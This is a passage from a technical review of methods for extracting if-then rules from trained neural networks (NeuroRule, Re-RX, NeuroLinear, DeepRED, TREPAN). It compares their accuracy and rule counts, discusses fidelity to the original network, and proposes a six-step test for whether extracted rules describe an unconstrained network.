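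Setiono calls this hidden-unit splitting, because each of the unit's values becomes its own output unit. Suppose the unit with 20 inputs takes three values, and its subnetwork has two hidden units, each with four inputs and three values. Two tables of 16 patterns and one table of nine combinations then replace the table of a million rows. Substitution now has an extra stage, because it goes from the inputs to the new hidden units, then to the old hidden unit, and finally to the class.

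Lu and colleagues did not need this step for most of their problems, but they mention one exception, a genetic classification task with 60 attributes. Setiono's examples come from molecular biology and signal processing.

Splitting does not help with every unit. Suppose a unit turns on when at least 10 of its 20 inputs are 1, and all combinations of inputs can occur. An exact set of if-then rules needs one rule for each choice of 10 inputs, or 184,756 rules, and no subnetwork can reduce that number. A single "at least 10 of these 20" rule would be enough, but *NeuroRule* does not produce rules of that form. Lu and colleagues stop splitting when a new subnetwork no longer simplifies the connections.

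When splitting does produce short rules, it may be because the subnetwork works differently from the unit. The unit adds up all 20 inputs, while the subnetwork only has to predict which interval the total falls in on the training records. It can ignore inputs that rarely change the interval, or rely on one input where the unit uses another that usually agrees with it. The final rules then describe both the subnetwork and the original network, and may omit an input that matters to the original unit.

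The subnetwork's errors also carry over into the rules. If each of three hidden units has a subnetwork that predicts its value correctly on 95% of records, all three predictions could be correct on as few as 85%. The rules may agree with the network more often than that, because some wrong values will not change the class. One can measure the loss by comparing each subnetwork's predictions with its unit's actual discrete values, which are already available as training targets.

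### Keeping discrete and continuous attributes apart

Many databases contain both kinds of attribute. *NeuroRule* cuts the continuous ones into intervals before training, which can cost accuracy, while *NeuroLinear* mixes both kinds in one weighted sum. Setiono, Baesens and Mues (2008), in *Recursive Neural Network Rule Extraction for Data With Mixed Attributes*, proposed an algorithm called Re-RX that never puts both kinds in the same condition. Hayashi, Tanaka and colleagues (2016), in *Recursive-Rule Extraction Algorithm with J48graft and Applications to Generating Credit Scores*, set out its steps:

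1. Train and prune a network on all the attributes.
2. Keep the attributes that the pruned network still uses and the records that it classifies correctly.
3. Generate rules from the discrete attributes alone, using a decision-tree program. If no discrete attributes are left, separate the classes with a weighted sum of the continuous ones and stop.
4. Check each rule. If it covers more than a set share of the records and its error rate is above a set limit, go back to step 1 with only the records it covers, leaving out the discrete attributes it already uses. If that leaves no discrete attributes, separate these records with a weighted sum of the continuous ones.

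Suppose a lender has 200 past applications, and one rule refuses applicants who rent their home and have no savings account. The rule covers 60 applications (30%) and is wrong about 15 of those (25%), so Re-RX would refine it if both limits were set at 10%. If income and loan size are the only attributes left, the refined rule might refuse these applicants only when their income minus 40% of the loan is below 5,000. Continuous attributes appear only at this lowest level, so most of the rule set consists of statements about categories.

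Hayashi and colleagues note that the repeated subdivision tends to produce more rules than other extraction methods, and sometimes too many for practical use. To address this, they replaced the decision-tree program with J48graft. *Use of an artificial intelligence‐based rule extraction approach* also sets out the algorithm, in a study on predicting emergency caesarean sections.

Re-RX rules also have a looser connection to the network than those of *NeuroRule*. The network selects the attributes and the records, but a decision tree then generates the discrete rules from the data, without using the hidden units. Because step 2 discards every record that the network misclassifies, the tree cannot learn to reproduce the network's mistakes. Each time step 4 goes back to step 1, it trains a new network on fewer records, so the finished rule set can draw on several networks, of which only the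 first was trained on all the records.

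## How accurate and how short the extracted rules were

Lu and colleagues compared NeuroRule with C4.5, a widely used decision-tree program, on a published set of ten test functions. Each function sorts the same kind of personal record into Group A or Group B, as Function 2 does. They left out Functions 8 and 10, which put too few records in one of the groups for the task to be meaningful. Each of the other eight had 1,000 training records and 1,000 test records, and these are the percentages classified correctly:

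| Function | Test, pruned network | Test, C4.5 | Network's lead on the test | Training, pruned network | Training, C4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |
| 2 | 100.0 | 96.0 | +4.0 | 96.3 | 98.7 |
| 3 | 100.0 | 99.1 | +0.9 | 98.5 | 99.5 |
| 4 | 92.9 | 89.7 | +3.2 | 90.6 | 94.0 |
| 5 | 93.1 | 94.4 | −1.3 | 90.4 | 96.8 |
| 6 | 90.9 | 91.7 | −0.8 | 90.1 | 94.0 |
| 7 | 91.4 | 93.6 | −2.2 | 91.9 | 98.1 |
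| 9 | 90.9 | 91.8 | −0.9 | 90.1 | 94.4 |

On the test records, the networks were more accurate than C4.5 on three functions, tied on one and less accurate on four. Their average accuracy was 94.9%, compared with 94.5% for C4.5. These results fit the claim in the paper's results section that the two methods are comparable, but not the stronger claim in its introduction that the extracted rules usually have a lower error rate than those from decision trees.

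On Functions 5, 6 and 9 the networks lost by only 8 to 13 records in 1,000, which could easily be chance. The paper also gives only one result per function, so readers can't tell how much it would change with another training set or different starting weights.

The 90% pruning threshold matters more. On all four functions where the networks did worse than C4.5, pruning ran until their training accuracy was close to 90%, while C4.5's stayed at or above 94%. Lu and colleagues do not report the accuracies before pruning, so the networks may have done worse because they were pruned so heavily, rather than because they could not learn the functions.

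### Rule counts for Functions 2 and 4

NeuroRule's advantage is clearer in the number of rules. For Function 2, it produced 4 rules and a default, while C4.5rules, which turns C4.5's trees into rules, produced 18. For Function 4, NeuroRule produced 5 and C4.5rules produced 20.

These totals make the difference look larger than it is, because C4.5rules produced rules for both groups, while NeuroRule produced them only for Group A and left Group B to the default. For Group A alone, NeuroRule produced four rules to C4.5rules' eight in one case, and five to its ten in the other.

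The way Lu and colleagues coded the inputs also helped NeuroRule. They divided salary into intervals of 25,000 and age into intervals of ten years, and every salary and age boundary in Functions 2 and 4 falls on one of these cuts. C4.5 had to find the boundaries from the raw numbers. One of its rules for Function 2 has a salary range of 51,638 to 98,469, where the function has 50,000 to 100,000. If the cuts had missed the functions' boundaries, NeuroRule could not have recovered the functions exactly, however well the network had learned them.

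Lu and colleagues say that C4.5rules used irrelevant attributes, such as the make of the car in one rule for Function 4, while NeuroRule used only attributes that appear in the original functions. Their claim about NeuroRule holds for Function 4 but not for Function 2, where three of its four rules, as derived from the network, depended on commission, which does not appear in the original function.

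### What the five rules for Function 4 get wrong

Function 4 depends on age, salary and education level, which runs from 0 to 4. A person belongs to Group A if their salary is in the range for their age and education:

| Age | Education level | Salary range for Group A |
|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 0 or 1 | 25,000 to 75,000 |
| Under 40 | 2 to 4 | 50,000 to 100,000 |
| 40 to 59 | 1 to 3 | 50,000 to 100,000 |
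| 40 to 59 | 0 or 4 | 75,000 to 125,000 |
| 60 or over | 0 or 1 | 25,000 to 75,000 |
| 60 or over | 2 to 4 | 50,000 to 100,000 |

Lu and colleagues tested each extracted rule on sets of up to 10,000 new records. On the largest set, the rules did as follows:

| Rule | Age | Education level | Salary | Records covered | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 40 to 59 | 0 or 1 | 75,000 to 100,000 | 239 | 100% |
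| R2 | under 60 | 2 to 4 | 50,000 to 100,000 | 1,463 | 92.3% |
| R3 | under 60 | 0 or 1 | 50,000 to 75,000 | 503 | 78.3% |
| R4 | 60 or over | 0 or 1 | below 75,000 | 597 | 89.4% |
| R5 | 60 or over | 2 to 4 | 50,000 to 100,000 | 802 | 100% |

The two tables show where the errors come from. R3 is wrong about people aged 40 to 59 with education level 0, for whom the correct salary range starts at 75,000. Since the generator spreads age, education and salary evenly, they should make up a quarter of the people R3 covers, which is close to the measured 21.7%. R2 makes the same mistake about people in that age group with level 4. R4 has no lower limit on salary, so it wrongly includes people who earn less than 25,000.

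The percentages leave out a larger group of errors, the members of Group A whom no rule covers. The rules never put anyone under 40 with a salary between 25,000 and 50,000 in Group A, or anyone of any age with a salary above 100,000. Because the attributes are evenly spread, the rules should miss about 510 members of Group A in 10,000 records, compared with about 290 people they wrongly put in Group A. Overall, the rules should be right about 92% of the time and miss roughly one in seven members of Group A.

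That 92% is close to the pruned network's 92.9% on its own test set, so rule extraction probably lost little accuracy. The errors seem to come from pruning. All five rules split education only between levels 1 and 2, but the function also separates level 0 from 1 and level 3 from 4 for people aged 40 to 59. Missing these two distinctions causes most of the errors. A higher threshold might have kept the input bits needed for them, and Lu and colleagues expected more accurate networks to give more accurate rules.

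Functions 2 and 4 are short lists of rules, so the tests show that NeuroRule can recover a short description, or most of one, when it exists. Testing how long and how accurate the rules would be on a task without a short description requires data that was not generated from rules.

### Five real data sets

Setiono reported reasonably compact and accurate rule sets from problems in molecular biology and signal processing, where he had to split hidden units. For NeuroLinear, Setiono and Liu ran a larger comparison on five public data sets. They split each one into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated the whole exercise ten times, which gave 100 networks per data set. These are the average test accuracies:

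| Data set | Records | Pruned networks | NeuroLinear rules | C4.5rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian credit approval | 690 | 83.84% | 83.64% | 84.22% |
| Boston housing | 506 | 81.52% | 80.60% | 83.81% |
| Cleveland heart disease | 297 | 78.92% | 78.15% | 75.45% |
| Wisconsin breast cancer | 699 | 94.57% | 95.73% | 95.28% |
| Sonar | 208 | 88.63% | 85.39% | 85.61% |

NeuroLinear's rules were more accurate than those of C4.5rules on two data sets and less accurate on three. Setiono and Liu found none of the differences statistically significant, but their test was not sensitive, because they ran C4.5rules through only one round of ten splits and the results varied widely from split to split. On the Boston data, even a difference of almost six percentage points would not have been significant.

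The numbers of rules differ much more:

| Data set | NeuroLinear, average (standard deviation) | C4.5rules, average (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Australian credit approval | 6.60 (4.40) | 14.60 (2.88) |
| Boston housing | 3.05 (3.23) | 15.20 (3.01) |
| Cleveland heart disease | 5.69 (4.25) | 12.90 (2.85) |
| Wisconsin breast cancer | 2.89 (2.52) | 8.90 (1.20) |
| Sonar | 7.03 (3.73) | 9.70 (1.57) |

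These gaps are very unlikely to be due to chance. But the rule counts don't include the length of the conditions, which makes NeuroLinear look better than it should. A condition in one of its rules can be a weighted sum of many attributes, while a condition in C4.5rules tests only one. The sonar data have 60 continuous attributes, so NeuroLinear's seven rules could be much harder to follow than the ten from C4.5rules.

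NeuroLinear's rule counts also vary more from run to run. On the Boston data the standard deviation is larger than the average, so some networks must have produced several times as many rules as others. Setiono and Liu's worked example, a heart-disease network, gave two rules and a default. This list is shorter than the average for that problem, so the example makes the method's rule lists look shorter than they usually are.

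Setiono and Liu give no figure for the rules' fidelity to the pruned networks, and the accuracies only loosely constrain it. On the Australian credit data, fidelity could be anywhere from 67.5% to 99.8%, depending on how many errors the networks and the rules had in common.

The breast-cancer task is easy by comparison, and it appears often in this literature. Kamruzzaman and Hasan (2010), in *Rule Extraction using Artificial Neural Networks*, used it to test REANN, a method that adds hidden units one at a time before pruning connections and clustering activations. They note that 65.5% of the cases are benign, so a single rule that classifies every tumour as benign would be that accurate. Their other data sets include one with 11 records in four classes and one with 14 records. Short rules are to be expected from so few records, and a handful of test cases cannot show that the rules hold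 more widely.

### Credit applications

Lenders have a practical reason to want rules, since they may have to explain why they turned an applicant down. *Building Credit-Risk Evaluation Expert Systems Using Neural Network Rule Extraction* (Baesens, Setiono and colleagues, 2001) uses data from two real credit-risk problems. It presents the extracted rules as a decision table, a grid that lists combinations of conditions with the decision for each. A loan officer can look up an applicant's combination in the table without reading through the rules in order.

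*Using Neural Network Rule Extraction and Decision Tables for Credit-Risk Evaluation* (Baesens, Setiono and colleagues, 2003) extended the work to three data sets and compared NeuroRule with TREPAN and Nefclass. Nefclass learns fuzzy rules, whose conditions, such as "income is high", can be partly true. TREPAN is a useful comparison because it ignores the hidden units. If it gives a short and accurate tree for the same problem, brevity and accuracy alone are not evidence that NeuroRule's rules follow the network's internal workings.

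### Deeper networks

All these networks have one hidden layer. In 2016 Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen, in *DeepRED*, extended an older method called CRED to networks with several. DeepRED does not cluster activation values beforehand. It lets C4.5 choose cut-offs as it builds decision trees between neighbouring layers:

1. Run the training cases through the network and record every activation value.
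2. Build a tree that predicts the output class from the last hidden layer, and turn it into rules such as "if unit 2 is above 0.5 and unit 1 is at most 0.6, then class 1".
3. For each condition in those rules, such as "unit 2 is above 0.5", build a tree that predicts from the layer before whether the condition holds.
4. Repeat until the conditions refer to the inputs.
5. Substitute the rules into one another layer by layer, and delete impossible rules and redundant conditions at each stage.

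Zilke and colleagues tried this on five networks. They trained four of them: one to tell handwritten 1s from other digits, one to recognise letters, and two on artificial functions of five attributes. They built the fifth by hand to compute the parity of eight bits. Their fidelity figures measure how closely the rules match the original network. They mention no weight penalty, so the figures for the four trained networks seem to refer to unconstrained networks. This is unusual, since most studies compare rules with the true classes or with a pruned network.

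Of 141 runs, 65 failed because they exceeded 10,000 megabytes of memory or 24 hours. The failure rate was highest for the handwritten digits, which have 784 inputs, where only four of 21 runs finished. Most of the memory failures came during substitution, where the number of candidate rules multiplies as it does in NeuroRule, but over more layers.

Removing inputs before extraction made DeepRED's rules shorter in the great majority of cases, and DeepRED could not process the digit network at all without this step. Zilke and colleagues tested the network with one input ignored at a time, then discarded the least important inputs as long as accuracy fell by no more than a set limit of 5% or 10%. The effect on fidelity varied, with the 10% limit giving the best fidelity on one of the artificial functions and much worse fidelity on the digits.

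Zilke and colleagues also trained C4.5 on the network's inputs and outputs, without looking inside the network. On the artificial function that compares attributes with one another, which a decision tree cannot easily express, DeepRED's best rules were shorter than C4.5's and matched the network better. On the other function, which suits a decision tree, C4.5 did clearly better on both measures.

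For the parity network, DeepRED used 150 of the 256 possible inputs to extract rules that matched the network on all 256. C4.5 never did better than guessing. But DeepRED's rule set had 128 rules with eight conditions each, or 1,024 conditions in total. The same function takes only about 50 conditions when written in stages, taking the parity of pairs of bits, then of pairs of results. DeepRED lost these stages when it rewrote its rules in terms of the inputs alone.

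### Pruning and retraining deep networks

The parity result depended on the hand-built weights. In *Re-Training Deep Neural Networks to Facilitate Boolean Concept Extraction*, González, Loza Mencía and Fürnkranz (2017) could not reproduce it with fully connected networks of the same shape that had learned parity by ordinary training. When DeepRED was given only part of the data, its rules were correct on at most half of the unseen inputs. Most of the logic was in the rules linking the inputs to the first hidden layer, and each of those rule sets used most of the inputs.

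González and colleagues therefore returned to the older idea of changing the network before extracting rules. They used 20 Boolean functions, including parity, with six to fourteen inputs each. They trained a network with three hidden layers on every possible input until it made no mistakes, then tried two kinds of retraining.

The first removes connections. It tries each one in turn, starting where the fewest neighbouring connections have gone, retrains the network and makes the deletion permanent if accuracy stays within one percentage point of the original. The other pushes hidden units towards −1 or 1 with a penalty on each unit's average activation size a, ignoring signs:

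0.99 · ln(0.99/a) + 0.01 · ln(0.01/(1 − a))

The penalty is 0.64 when a is 0.5, 0.07 when a is 0.9 and zero when a is 0.99. González and colleagues raised its strength in steps and restored the last saved weights if accuracy fell.

Removing connections conflicts with keeping activations near their extremes. Pruning alone removed a large share of the connections, but the activation values of the remaining units spread more evenly over their range. When González and colleagues applied the activation penalty first and kept it on during pruning, the values stayed near the extremes, but far fewer connections could be removed. Their explanation is that each remaining unit in a heavily pruned network has to represent more logic, which takes more than two values. Consistent with this, rules that split every unit's activation at zero were much less accurate for networks that had only been pruned.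 For networks also trained with the activation penalty, one cut-off per unit was enough.

In one example, retraining the network cut the number of conditions in the rules between layers from 43 to 16. Both sets of rules simplify to the correct function, which is true if x₁, x₃ and x₅ are all 1, or if x₂ is 1 and x₀, x₃, x₄ and x₅ are all 0. In the original network, 28 of the 43 conditions describe two hidden units whose only contribution to the final answer is that x₅ must be 1.

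The rules extracted from the retrained network use both ends of one hidden unit's range. The unit's activation is close to −1 when the first half of the function is true and close to 1 when the second half is true, and the rules treat anything in between as false. "On" and "off" would not be enough to describe this unit, even after training that favours extreme values.

Pruning also helped when DeepRED had less data. With a quarter of the possible inputs, rules from the pruned networks were more accurate than C4.5 on the remaining inputs for 16 of the 20 functions. Rules from networks without retraining did not differ significantly from C4.5. No variant exceeded 50% accuracy on parity.

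However, the comparison with C4.5 is uneven because C4.5 received only a quarter of the inputs, while training the networks and deciding which connections to remove used all of them. The result shows that pruning makes it easier to recover from a few examples what a network has already learned, but not that training a network and extracting rules is a better way to learn from those examples.

The original networks made no mistakes on any possible input, so the accuracy of the rules is also their fidelity to the unconstrained network. This match is rare in this literature, and González and colleagues could arrange it only because the functions were small enough to list completely. With such a match, any correct rule set would score 100% on both measures, whether or not it resembles what happens inside the network.

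## Testing whether the rules describe the original network

González and colleagues could compare their rules with the original network on every possible input. For *NeuroRule*, Lu and colleagues reported accuracy but not fidelity. In *Understanding Neural Networks via Rule Extraction*, Setiono and Liu argue that the rules make a network understandable by explaining its predictions, and that the rules preserve the high accuracy of the "original networks". "Original" could mean the network before or after pruning, and their claim is much better supported for the pruned network.

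### Pruning as the removal of redundancy

There is a good case that pruning leaves the important part of a network intact. The Function 2 network started with 356 random weights and was trained on 1,000 records, in which seven of the nine attributes had no bearing on the class. Without a penalty, many of its weights on irrelevant attributes such as car make or zip code would have partly kept their random starting values. Deleting such weights removes nothing that the network learned about the task. In *NeuroLinear*, Setiono and Liu expect a penalty to shrink the irrelevant connections, so that deleting them has little or no effect on accuracy. Setiono thought pruning was more important for detecting the relevant inputs than for removing redundant connections.

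The product test gives this view some mathematical support because it guarantees that a single small deletion does not change the class of any training case that the network classifies confidently and correctly. The test results for Functions 1, 2 and 3 also support it. The pruned networks classified all of those test records correctly, so any other network that classifies 99% of them correctly must agree with the pruned one on exactly 99%.

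The other functions are a problem for this view because pruning to the 90% threshold made their networks less accurate. Some of the deleted connections must therefore have affected the classification, although Lu and colleagues say the aim of pruning is to remove redundant links and nodes without increasing the error rate. They also say that rule extraction preserves the pruned network's accuracy, but they do not report how often the pruned network or the rules agreed with the original network.

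### Thrun's objection

Thrun objected to extraction methods that require people to build a special kind of network. He argued that this requirement would exclude most existing networks, whose designers had hardly considered rule extraction. It would also discourage distributed representations, in which many hidden units share the information about a case and no single unit stands for a clear condition. Researchers often credited such representations with helping networks to generalise. The survey by Andrews and colleagues also distinguishes extraction methods partly by whether they rely on a special training scheme.

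Thrun's own method, validity-interval analysis, takes the network as it is and proves rules about it. It assumes that a rule's conditions hold but that the network gives the opposite class, and then looks for a contradiction. Suppose a hidden unit has three inputs between 0 and 1, weights of 0.8, 0.5 and −0.4, and a threshold of 0.6. It feeds the Group A output with a weight of 5, and the other hidden units contribute −2. The proposed rule is "if x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1, then Group A":

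1. Assume that the output is at most 0.5, which means Group B. Then 5α − 2 ≤ 0, so the activation value α is at most 0.4.
2. The hyperbolic tangent is at most 0.4 only if the unit's weighted sum is at most 0.424.
3. With x₁ and x₂ at 1, the sum is 0.7 − 0.4x₃, so x₃ must be at least 0.69.

There is no contradiction, because x₃ can be 0.69 or more. The method therefore does not accept the rule. Adding the condition "x₃ is at most 0.6" produces a contradiction, which proves the narrower rule. In a larger network, linear programming tightens the range of every unit in turn, working forwards and backwards through the layers.

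A proven rule matches the network on every input it covers, including inputs that no data set contains. The drawback is the number of rules. Thrun trained a network on 8,192 positions of a robot arm with five joints and extracted rules about which positions would avoid hitting the table. One rule needs only upper limits on two joints, 90.5° and 27.3°, and covers 17.1% of all positions. Near the boundary between safe and unsafe positions, the rules were much narrower:

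| Number of rules | Share of positions covered |
|---|---|
| 10 | 30.2% |
| 100 | 47.8% |
| 1,000 | 61.6% |
| 10,000 | 84.4% |

A set of 10,000 rules is too long to serve as an explanation. Thrun doubted that any technique could turn arbitrary networks into rule sets that are both accurate and compact. Setiono and Liu could reasonably answer that a few rules about a simplified network are more useful than thousands about the original, but they could then no longer claim that the short rules describe the original.

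Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN accepts any trained network and gives up some agreement with it to keep the extracted tree small enough to read. They describe it in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, where they list Setiono and Liu's method among those that place requirements on a network's architecture or training.

### Good rules or an explanation

Zhou argued that researchers had confused using a network to find accurate, readable rules about the data with finding rules that explain how a particular network works. These aims conflict whenever the network makes a mistake, because correcting the mistake makes the rules more accurate but reduces their fidelity to the network.

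He therefore proposed dropping fidelity as a criterion when the aim is to find good rules, and dropping accuracy when the aim is to explain the network. In the Wisconsin breast-cancer experiments, NeuroLinear's rules averaged 95.73% accuracy and the pruned networks 94.57%. A doctor who wants a good classifier would welcome the difference, but it is a defect for someone studying the networks, because the rules must disagree with them on at least 1.16% of cases.

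On this view, NeuroRule does not need to match an unconstrained network, because rules for querying a database can be good wherever they came from. But Zhou also held that if another technique is more accurate on a problem, people should use it instead. C4.5 was more accurate than the pruned networks on four of NeuroRule's eight functions, so the argument for NeuroRule there depends on how short its rules are. The claim to make networks understandable falls under Zhou's other aim, which does require fidelity.

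Zhou's definition compares the rules with "the trained neural network", as if there were only one, but NeuroRule produces three, none of them unconstrained.

### What accuracy leaves open

Two models can disagree on a case only if at least one of them is wrong. If their error rates are e₁ and e₂, the share of cases on which they disagree lies between the difference |e₁ − e₂| and the sum e₁ + e₂. (The sum cannot usefully exceed 1.) These are the limits for some pairs of accuracies:

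| Accuracy of one network | Accuracy of the other | Share of cases on which they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 10% |
| 98% | 90% | 8% to 12% |
| 95% | 90% | 5% to 15% |
| 90% | 90% | 0% to 20% |

The range is narrow only if one of the networks is nearly perfect.

Craven and Shavlik measured both fidelity and accuracy, so their results show where real cases fall within these limits. They tested TREPAN on four tasks: diagnosing heart disease, recognising promoters (stretches of DNA where gene copying begins), recognising protein-coding DNA, and predicting the party of members of Congress from their votes.

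| Task | Network's accuracy | Tree's accuracy | Possible disagreement | Measured disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 2.7% to 33.7% | 5.9% |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 3.0% to 21.8% | 14.3% |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 91.4% | 2.7% to 14.5% | 7.6% |
| Voting | 92.2% | 90.8% | 1.4% to 17.0% | 4.1% |

Comparing the accuracies of a tree and its network doesn't show how often they disagree. On both the heart-disease and promoter datasets, the tree was about three percentage points less accurate than the network, but the promoter tree disagreed with its network more than twice as often as the heart-disease tree did.

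### A test in six steps

To find out whether NeuroRule's rules describe what an ordinary network would have learned, one could proceed as follows:

1. Train an unconstrained network on the same records as the penalised one, with the same input coding, hidden units and starting weights.
2. Save the penalised, pruned and discretised networks and the rule set. On new cases, count how often each disagrees with the unconstrained network and with the stage before it.
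3. Repeat this from many random starts, and also count how often two unconstrained networks disagree with each other.
4. Measure fidelity separately on the cases the unconstrained network gets right and the cases it gets wrong.
5. Measure fidelity again on inputs that break the correlations in the training data.
6. Change inputs that the rules omit, and count how often the unconstrained network's class changes.

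The last two steps need no new labels. Fidelity is measured only against the network's outputs, so a tester can invent any number of records and run them through the network. This would have been practical even in 1995, because the networks had only a few hundred weights.

### The network to compare with

For NeuroRule, training an unconstrained network means setting the penalty strengths ε₁ and ε₂ to zero. It also requires a stopping criterion, because the cross-entropy can keep falling as the weights grow. Craven and Shavlik used the error on a separate set of cases to decide when to stop, which also limits the weights to some extent. Many people who don't intend to extract rules add weight decay to improve accuracy on new cases. It is best to train the network as an ordinary user would, and to choose the training method before seeing any rules.

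Results on the Cleveland heart-disease data suggest the choice of network matters. Craven and Shavlik's networks averaged 84.5% accuracy, and Setiono and Liu's pruned networks averaged 78.92%. If both had been tested on the same records, their predictions would have differed on at least 5.6% of them. Pruning may not be the only reason for the gap, because Craven and Shavlik also chose the number of hidden units separately for each training set and used 303 records instead of 297.

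A network without a penalty would still be partly constrained if it received NeuroRule's 86 coded bits. Salaries of 51,000 and 74,000 have the same code, so the network cannot treat them differently. Comparing it with a network that receives the raw numbers would show how much the coding contributes.

Comparing each stage with the one before shows where the disagreements arise. Suppose the results on 1,000 new records with two classes are:

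| Change | Records that change class |
|---|---|
| From the unconstrained to the penalised network | 40 |
| From the penalised to the pruned network | 60 |
| From the pruned to the discretised network | 10 |
| From the discretised network to the rule set | 0 |

A study that compared the rules only with the pruned network would report a fidelity of 99%. But the rules could disagree with the unconstrained network on anywhere from 10 to 110 records, because a later change can undo an earlier one. Step 2 therefore also compares every stage directly with the unconstrained network.

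The precision of these figures depends on the number of test cases. With 1,000 cases, a measured fidelity of 95% is uncertain by about 1.4 percentage points either way. A tenth of the sonar data is about 21 cases, so a single disagreement between the rules and the network changes fidelity by almost five points.

### How much training runs differ by chance

Two unconstrained networks with different random starts will not agree on every case. Suppose such networks agree with each other on 95% of cases on average, and the rules agree with each of them on 94%. The rules then differ from an unconstrained network about as much as another unconstrained network does, so they fairly describe what such networks tend to learn from these data, though not what any one network learned. If the networks agreed with each other on 99% of cases, 94% agreement with the rules would mean that simplification had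 changed what was learned.

In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) studied this kind of difference in much larger networks. They trained 30 unpruned networks to recognise objects in ImageNet photographs, which fall into 1,000 classes, and 30 more at each of several levels of pruning. Pruning removed the smallest weights in stages during training. For each of the 50,000 test images, they compared the most common label among the unpruned networks with the most common label among the 30 at each level of pruning. They also tested whether each class had gained or lost more accuracy than the average. For comparison, they rounded the weights of unpruned networks to 16-bit numbers.

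| Change to the networks | Average accuracy | Images whose most common label changed | Classes with a significant relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | | |
| Weights rounded to 16 bits | 76.65% | 2,019 | 58 |
| 30% of weights removed | 76.46% | 1,819 | 68 |
| 50% removed | 75.87% | 2,193 | 170 |
| 70% removed | 75.02% | 3,073 | 372 |
| 90% removed | 72.60% | 5,136 | 637 |

The most common label changed for 2,019 images after rounding to 16 bits, which should barely affect a network. This is probably because Hooker and colleagues trained a separate group of networks for each condition, and the vote on these images was close enough to change from one group to another. The class counts fit this explanation. With 1,000 classes and a 5% significance level, about 50 should show a significant change by chance alone, and 58 did. Hooker and colleagues do not report a comparison between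 two groups of unpruned networks, which would show whether this explanation is correct.

If about 2,000 changed labels are due to chance, removing 30% of the weights had no visible effect on the labels. This supports Setiono and Liu's view that many connections are redundant. Removing 90% changed the labels of about 3,000 more images, or 6% of the test set, so some of those connections were not redundant. NeuroRule removed 95% of the connections in the Function 2 network, but the percentages are hard to compare because the ImageNet networks still had millions of weights after pruning.

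The majority vote also hides differences between individual networks. If 16 of 30 networks label an image "crab" and 14 label it "lobster", the majority label is "crab", but about half of the possible pairs of networks disagree. Because a rule set comes from one network, a test of rules should compare individual networks as well.

Rounding did less damage than pruning in these experiments. After the most severe rounding, to 8-bit weights, 119 classes changed significantly, compared with 637 after 90% pruning. We can infer little from this about the discretised network in NeuroRule, because an 8-bit weight can take 256 values, while NeuroRule allows each hidden activation only two or three.

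### Agreement on the network's mistakes

Overall fidelity can be high just because the rules and the network are both usually right. Their agreement on the network's mistakes is more informative, because the rules cannot match those mistakes by classifying the examples correctly. With two classes, one can calculate this agreement from the overall fidelity and the accuracies of the rules and the network.

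On the promoter task, TREPAN's tree and the network disagreed on 14.3% of cases, and the network was right on 3.0 percentage points more cases than the tree. In a disagreement between two classes, exactly one of the two is right. The network was therefore right in 8.65% of all cases where the tree was wrong, and the tree was right in 5.65% where the network was wrong. The network made mistakes on 9.4% of cases in total, so the tree repeated only 3.75 of those 9.4 points, or 40%. The same calculation for all four tasks gives:

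| Task | Overall fidelity | Fidelity where the network is right | Fidelity where the network is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 94.1% | 95% | 90% |
| Promoters | 85.7% | 90% | 40% |
| Protein coding | 92.4% | 95% | 58% |
| Voting | 95.9% | 97% | 83% |

The heart-disease tree reproduces most of its network's mistakes, but the trees for the two DNA tasks fail to reproduce many of their networks' mistakes. This is true even for protein coding, where overall fidelity is above 92%. The protein-coding tree is therefore a much less reliable guide to when its network fails than to the network's predictions overall.

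A tree may repeat a network's mistakes without following the network, since any two classifiers may fail on the same difficult cases. A decision tree trained only on the true classes would be a useful comparison. Craven and Shavlik trained such trees with C4.5 and found them less accurate than TREPAN's on all four tasks, but they did not report how often the C4.5 trees agreed with the networks.

Pruning, too, seems to change a network's answers mostly on difficult cases. For the ImageNet photographs whose most common label changed, the unpruned networks were right only 39.81% of the time, compared with 81.20% for the others. Part of this gap follows from how Hooker and colleagues selected the photographs, because two different labels cannot both be right. But 85 people who examined 1,230 photographs, without knowing which were which, also found differences:

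| Description of the photograph | Label changed | Label unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| The official label is wrong or cannot be determined | 20.05% | 8.90% |
| Several objects could each supply the label | 59.15% | 39.53% |
| The class closely resembles others | 43.55% | 8.9% |

The losses were also uneven across classes. Among the classes whose accuracy changed significantly, the average loss was larger than the average gain. Heavy pruning can therefore make a network much less accurate on a few classes while its overall accuracy stays much the same. It would be sensible to report the fidelity of extracted rules by class and for any small group the user cares about, such as applicants whom a lender refused.

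Hooker and colleagues also report results for CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, but these are inconsistent. They state that 90% pruning changed the most common label for 16.17% of the test images, and that an unpruned network correctly labelled 50.41% of a sample of the changed images. At that rate, the unpruned network would have mislabelled about 8% of the test set on the changed images alone, but its total error rate was 5.9%. The sample may have come from a different level of pruning. The ImageNet figures are consistent when checked the same way.

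### Records that break a correlation

In both the training and test records for Function 2, people with high salaries had no commission, so the test records could not show which of the two a model relies on. A better test would draw salary and commission independently. Salaries are spread evenly from 20,000 to 150,000, so about 58% of people earn at least 75,000 and therefore have no commission. With independent draws, about 24% of records would have a low salary and no commission, and another 24% would have a high salary and some commission. Neither combination occurs in the training data.

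One could run these records through the unconstrained network and compare its classes with those from the rules. If they agree, the rules also describe how the network classifies such people. If they disagree, the simpler network has probably come to rely on a different input. Both networks could have learned the same mistaken connection between commission and the class, so high fidelity would not mean the classes are correct.

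TREPAN builds its trees partly from artificial cases classified by the network. It considers at least 1,000 cases before each split, generating more when too few training cases reach a branch. The generated cases must meet the conditions that lead to the branch, but TREPAN otherwise draws each attribute's value separately and so ignores most correlations in the data. However, Craven and Shavlik measured fidelity on ordinary test cases, so their figures do not show how well the trees match the networks on unusual combinations of attribute values.

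Not every invented record makes a useful test. The bits 000101 do not represent any salary, so it hardly matters if the rules and the network disagree about them. Disagreement about a person with a low salary and no commission does matter, because such people exist and might appear in another database. One should therefore invent records by changing the attribute values and then coding them as bits, and report the results separately from those on ordinary records.

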